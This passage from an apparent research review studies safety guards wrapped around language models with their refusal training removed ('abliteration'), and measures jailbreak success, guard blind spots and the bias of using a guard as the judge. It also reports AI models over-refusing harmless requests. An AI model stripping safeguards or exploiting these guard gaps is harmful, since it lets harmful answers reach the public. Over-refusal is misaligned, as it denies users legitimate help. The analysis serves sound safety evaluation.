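With a stripped generator, this source of correlation should mostly disappear, since the difficulty of a request depends largely on how firmly the model refuses it. Any remaining correlation would come from the guards' own tendency to miss the same things. Alotaibi and Ahmed's figures are not enough to measure this tendency. The guard's failures hardly correlated with those of the other safeguards (0.01 to 0.11), but the guard blocked nearly everything, which left too few failures to compare. They also treated the guard's checks of the request and the answer as one layer, although the correlation between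 these two checks matters most to an operator with an input and an output classifier.

Yang offers a convenient way to express that correlation. If P is the share of harmful items that every layer misses, and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates, then

equivalent layers = ln P / ln g

Two layers count as 2 if they fail independently, and as 1 if they are equally accurate and always fail together. In Yang's test of agent actions, the two language-model judges count as about 1.3 layers, and the text-matching rules with one judge count as about 2.1. An operator can calculate this number for a pair of guards from a single labelled set of requests and answers.

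Yang also found that a layer's accuracy by itself doesn't reliably show how much the layer adds to a setup. An extra pack of rules lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting an action as missed unless the layer stopped it outright. But the pack caught no harmful action that had got past any combination of three judges. Replacing a guard with one that scores better on a benchmark could likewise add nothing if the setup's other guard already catches the additional cases.

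A block rate can greatly overstate how much harm a safeguard prevents. In one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Llama 2, a probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, yet the setup gave harmful answers to almost the same prompts as the unprotected model, because nearly all the blocked attacks would have failed anyway. If Llama 2's safety training were removed, many of those blocks would prevent a harmful answer, provided the probe still worked after the edit. A test on an aligned model can therefore make a safeguard look useless even when it would help a model without safety training.

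Testing the safeguards separately also overestimated how well they would work together. Separate tests of the six safeguards on Vicuna predicted that 47% of attacks would get past all of them, but 57% succeeded when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the assembled setup. On Llama 2, the prediction was 1% and the result was 6%. They also tested four pairs of safeguards, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

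### Harmless requests turned away

The guard worked against the first attack, but it also left more harmless requests unanswered. Vicuna without the guard failed to answer 8 of 100 harmless requests that JailbreakBench pairs with its harmful ones, and 26 went unanswered with the guard in place. On 400 harmless requests from OR-Bench, the share left unanswered rose from 16% to 35%.

These figures combine the model's refusals with the guard's blocks. The guard itself must have blocked between 18 and 26 of the 100 paired requests, and between 19% and 35% of the OR-Bench ones. A stripped generator refuses almost nothing, so the combined rate with one would fall within those ranges, assuming that its answers did not set off the guard more often. Llama 2 with no guard refused 50% of the paired requests and 88% of the OR-Bench ones. On this evidence, a stripped model behind a guard would refuse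 far fewer harmless requests than Llama 2 does and leak less under the first attack. This comparison is the strongest support for the arrangement in these results, but Llama 2 is an old and unusually cautious model, and a newer aligned model would be harder to beat. The guarded stripped model would still refuse more harmless requests than Vicuna alone.

All seven safeguards together rejected 83 of the 100 paired requests, including 23 that no single safeguard had rejected. They also rejected 398 of 400 requests from OR-Bench. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra rejections to the system prompt and the voting step, which change what the model writes. Two classifiers that only pass or block text should not interact in this way, so their combined rejection rate should be no higher than the sum of their separate rates.

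Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) argue in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that such drawbacks are unavoidable. They hypothesise that no guard can minimise residual risk, lost usefulness and lost usability all at once. Residual risk is the probability that a guard accepts a harmful answer, lost usefulness is the drop in an answer's quality after filtering, and lost usability covers wrongly blocked text and added delay. They tested commercial filters, small classifiers and general language models acting as moderators, and concluded that stronger security often reduces usability. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the products in the comparison.

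For a single guard, the hypothesis is nearly true by definition, because lowering the guard's threshold can only add flags. But a better guard doesn't have to raise more false alarms. Karne's WildGuard stopped about half of the flipped requests and Llama Guard 3 stopped 7% when both were set to flag 1% of ordinary messages.

Kumar and colleagues' definition of residual risk is also too narrow for comparing generators. It covers only harmful answers and leaves out how often the generator writes them, which is what removing safety training changes most.

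If the guard is small, its delay matters less than its false refusals. General language models used as moderators typically run 5 to 10 times slower than classifiers, according to the work that Kuamr and colleagues review. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) found that a small classifier took about 0.1 seconds, while the model took roughly 8 seconds to write its answer.

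### When a guard keeps the score

Abdulkadir's main experiment shows a problem with using a guard to measure safety. Abdulkadir put the classifier around Mistral 7B Instruct, an ordinary model. The classifier reads the request and the answer together and replaces the answer with a stock refusal when the estimated probability of harm reaches a cut-off. The cut-off is 0.5 in "mild" mode and 0.8 in "strict" mode. These names are misleading because the higher cut-off in "strict" mode blocks fewer answers.

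The test used 50 requests for malicious code, 50 well-known jailbreak prompts and 50 harmless requests. The table gives the share of final answers that the classifier labelled harmful when the system prompt contained no safety rules.

| Filter | Malicious code | Jailbreak prompts | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 98% | 42% |
| Mild (0.5) | 44% | 90% | 22% |
| Strict (0.8) | 38% | 90% | 32% |

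The filter appears to achieve little, but the same classifier did the filtering and the scoring. In mild mode, the filter replaces every Mistral answer that scores 0.5 or more with a stock refusal. If the scoring also counted answers as harmful from 0.5 upwards, as is usual, then every answer still counted as harmful after filtering would have to be one of these refusals, flagged because of the request next to it. Llama Guard tends to make the same kind of error, flagging blank answers after unsafe requests. Any harmful answer that the classifier missed would appear in the table as safe.

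In the code column, the 0.8 cut-off scored 38% and the 0.5 cut-off scored 44%, although on a fixed set of answers the higher cut-off could never leave fewer harmful ones. The difference is three requests out of 50, and Mistral wrote new answers for each configuration, so chance can explain it. Abdulkadir acknowledges the small samples and warns that the filter and the measurements share any blind spot. The paper shows that a standard search program finds good configurations quickly, but a program that minimises these scores would also fit the setup to the classifier's mistakes.

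Studies of abliteration have the same weakness in a milder form when they use a guard as the judge. Arditi and colleagues scored their edited models' answers in two ways, with a search for refusal phrases and with Llama Guard 2, which judged whether each answer was safe. A harmful answer that Llama Guard 2 missed counted as safe. If h is the true share of harmful answers, r the judge's recall and f its false positive rate, the measured share is

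m = h × r + (1 − h) × f

Suppose that a stripped model gives harmful answers to 90% of requests and an aligned model to 6%, and that the judge has a recall (r) of 70% and a false positive rate (f) of 4%. The judge then reports about 63% for the stripped model and 8% for the aligned one. This makes the stripped model look safer than it is and the aligned model slightly less safe, and shrinks the difference between them from 84 percentage points to 55. A researcher who knows r and f for each model's answers can recover the true share of harmful answers as (m − f) / (r − f), where m is the share the judge reports. Published recall figures are not enough for this correction, because the judge may do better or worse on a stripped model's answers.

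The error grows when a guard also filters the answers. Suppose the filter passes 30 harmful answers and a different guard with 70% recall acts as the judge. If the two guards' misses are independent, the judge flags 21 of the 30. If the guards miss mostly the same answers, it flags only a few. If one guard does both jobs with the same threshold and text, it flags none.

Alotaibi and Ahmed avoided this by grading with a general language model that followed a scoring rubric and had no part in the attack or the defence. The grader still declined to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second grader from another developer judged 167 of those to be harmful. Counting the declined answers as safe would have lowered the attack's success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each affected safeguard. A generator stripped of its safety training writes more harmful answers, so its graders would probably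 decline more often.

One of the two researchers also labelled 618 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. Most were answers on which the grader had given conflicting verdicts or none. The researcher called 494 of the answers harmful, and the grader had called 342 of those (69%) harmful. When the researcher later relabelled 124 of the answers, 93% of the labels stayed the same. The sample was deliberately difficult, so the grader's recall is probably higher on typical answers. But any harmful answers it misses make a setup look safer than it is.

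### Rules in the system prompt

Safety rules in the system prompt depend on the generator to follow them, so they should work best on a model that already tends to refuse.

The tests fit that expectation. The system prompt in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack cut the first attack's success on Llama 2 from 15% to 5%, but made no difference on Vicuna (75% against 74%). It did reduce Vicuna's harmful answers to the plain requests from 7% to 3%, and it raised refusals of the harmless paired requests from 8% to 39%. Abdulkadir tried four rules against jailbreaks and malicious code on Mistral. Without a filter, the classifier judged 50% of the answers to the code requests harmful with all four rules and 48% with no rules.

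In a small, informal test reported on a blog, rules in the system prompt raised the refusal rate by 6 points on abliterated models and by 33 on aligned ones. A test this small is weak evidence, and Arditi and colleagues' results for Llama 2 show that a system prompt can sometimes restrain an abliterated model considerably. Still, an operator would be unwise to rely on a system prompt in place of a guard.

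### A stripped model for hire

Abliteration.ai commercially offers a model with its safety training removed and an optional layer of rules. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes the company as a Palo Alto startup whose latest product is based on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The company removed the refusals with orthogonalisation, the weight edit behind abliteration, and claims that the model's other abilities are unchanged. Young's measurements of other abliterated models are a reason to check this claim.

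The company's home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, promises "AI that does what you allow and nothing you don't". Keeping that promise would depend on the Policy Gateway. Customers write their rules as code, and the gateway can allow, refuse, rewrite, redact or escalate. Rewriting and redaction improve on a plain block because they could give a user the safe part of an answer. But "nothing you don't" implies perfect recall, and the best of the nine guards that Feng and colleagues tested caught 81% of harmful answers.

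The gateway protects a business against misuse by its own staff or users, but a customer who wants harmful answers can leave the rules out. The limits that matter for the public are those the company imposes on every customer. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. Ordinary abliteration would probably remove such limits, since Orr's abliterated models complied with 90% of child exploitation requests. If so, the company must have made a more selective edit, trained some refusals back in or added its own filter, and only a filter would be an example of a guard restoring safety.

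SC Media reports that the company is working on preventing violence but has no robust identity checks. By default, it also keeps no record of what customers send. This protects a security team's confidential work but leaves little to investigate after abuse. Without stored traffic, the company would have to rely on customers' own logs to tune a filter's threshold.

According to SC Media's summary of the interview, the co-founder, named only as Devon, told TechCrunch that the aim is to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by modelling attackers. There is demand for this. Gizmodo reports that many customers of Anthropic's Fable 5 complained in 2026 that it refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. Some security firms told TechCrunch that uncensored models help with advanced red-teaming, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves.

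Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert quoted in the same report, compares abliterated models to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objects that American companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* recommends testing open models for resistance to abliteration before release. It also recommends legal obligations that extend to inference providers, the companies that run models for others.

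Guards are well suited to obligations on inference providers, because customers of a hosted model never receive the weights. Such an obligation wouldn't reach someone who downloads GLM-5.3 and abliterates it at home, but it would cover people who lack the hardware to run such a large model. Defenders would keep their access if the provider could switch the guard off for customers whose identity and purpose it had checked.

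### A direct test

A direct test could start from Llama 3.1 8B, which Orr and Dombrowski and colleagues have already measured before and after abliteration. The three generators would be the original, an abliterated copy and Dolphin 3.0 8B, an uncensored fine-tune of the same model. Testing a second model family would show whether the results hold more widely.

Each generator would answer every request with no guard in place. The researchers would then run the guards on the stored requests and answers, and use the verdicts to work out what each setup would have blocked. All the setups would share the same answers, which would remove the kind of noise seen in Abdulkadir's two filter modes.

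The harmful requests should come in Karne's three wordings, indirect, direct and blunt, and people should check that rewording hasn't changed the meaning of any request. The requests should be new, since guards may have trained on the public benchmarks. The harmless set should resemble the traffic of an uncensored service, with plenty of violent fiction and security work. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one of their probes to flag 1% of general instructions, but it flagged 26% of the harmless JailbreakBench requests. With 10,000 harmless requests, half could be used to set the thresholds and half to measure the resulting false positive rate. On 5,000 requests, a rate of 1% has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points.

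WildGuard is a reasonable choice for checking inputs because it did well on indirect requests. Qwen3Guard 8B suits outputs because it had the highest recall on answers in Feng and colleagues' test and was little affected by refusal phrases. Also testing Qwen3Guard in both positions would show how much protection an operator loses by using one guard twice. Testing a copy retrained on harmful and harmless rewrites, following Karne, would show how much protection the retraining adds.

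An aligned model refuses some harmless requests itself, so its refusals count toward a setup's false positive rate. To see how the guards respond to different generators, the researchers should keep each guard's threshold fixed. To find out which setup is safer, they should compare setups that turn away the same total share of harmless requests. If the original Llama refuses 3% of them with no guard, for example, the guards around the abliterated copy could be set to block 3% in total. The leak rates would then show whether the original alone or the guarded copy is safer.

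People should grade the answers without knowing which generator wrote them or what the guards decided. They need a written rule for partial answers before they begin, and specialists should grade answers on subjects such as chemistry. Grading everything would be expensive, so they could grade every answer that passed both guards and a random sample of the rest, then weight the sample to estimate the totals. They could also use an automatic grader to cover more answers, measuring its recall and false positive rate separately for each generator.

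If a setup can pass doubtful cases to a human reviewer, researchers should report the results twice, once counting those cases as stopped and once as missed. In Yang's study, this choice reversed five conclusions. Yang also found that a provider had served a different version of one judge in 50 of 112 batches, so researchers should record the version of every hosted model in the test on each call.

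The earlier figures give an idea of how many requests the test needs. Karne's counts imply that WildGuard would let through 298 of 647 indirect requests to a stripped model, and that an aligned model would answer 180 of those. If an output guard then caught 70% of the harmful answers, about 14% of the requests would leak from the stripped model and about 8% from the aligned one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two leak rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each generator needs about

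n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

requests. For 14% and 8% this gives about 420, so 750 requests in each wording would leave some margin. Sending the same requests to every generator should reduce the number further.

The test could not distinguish the two guarded setups using blunt requests. Their expected leaks are about 2 and 1 in 647 requests, and telling those rates apart would take more than 15,000. Blunt requests are more useful for setting an upper limit on the leak rate. If none of 750 leaked from the stripped model behind both guards, the true rate would very probably be below 0.4%.

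Measuring the output guard's recall to within 3 percentage points, if it is around 70%, requires about 900 harmful answers. At Orr's compliance rates, the abliterated model would need about 920 blunt requests to produce that many, and the original about 15,000. The researchers would therefore have to get most of the original's harmful answers with the indirect wording, and compare the guard's recall on the two models using only answers to that wording.
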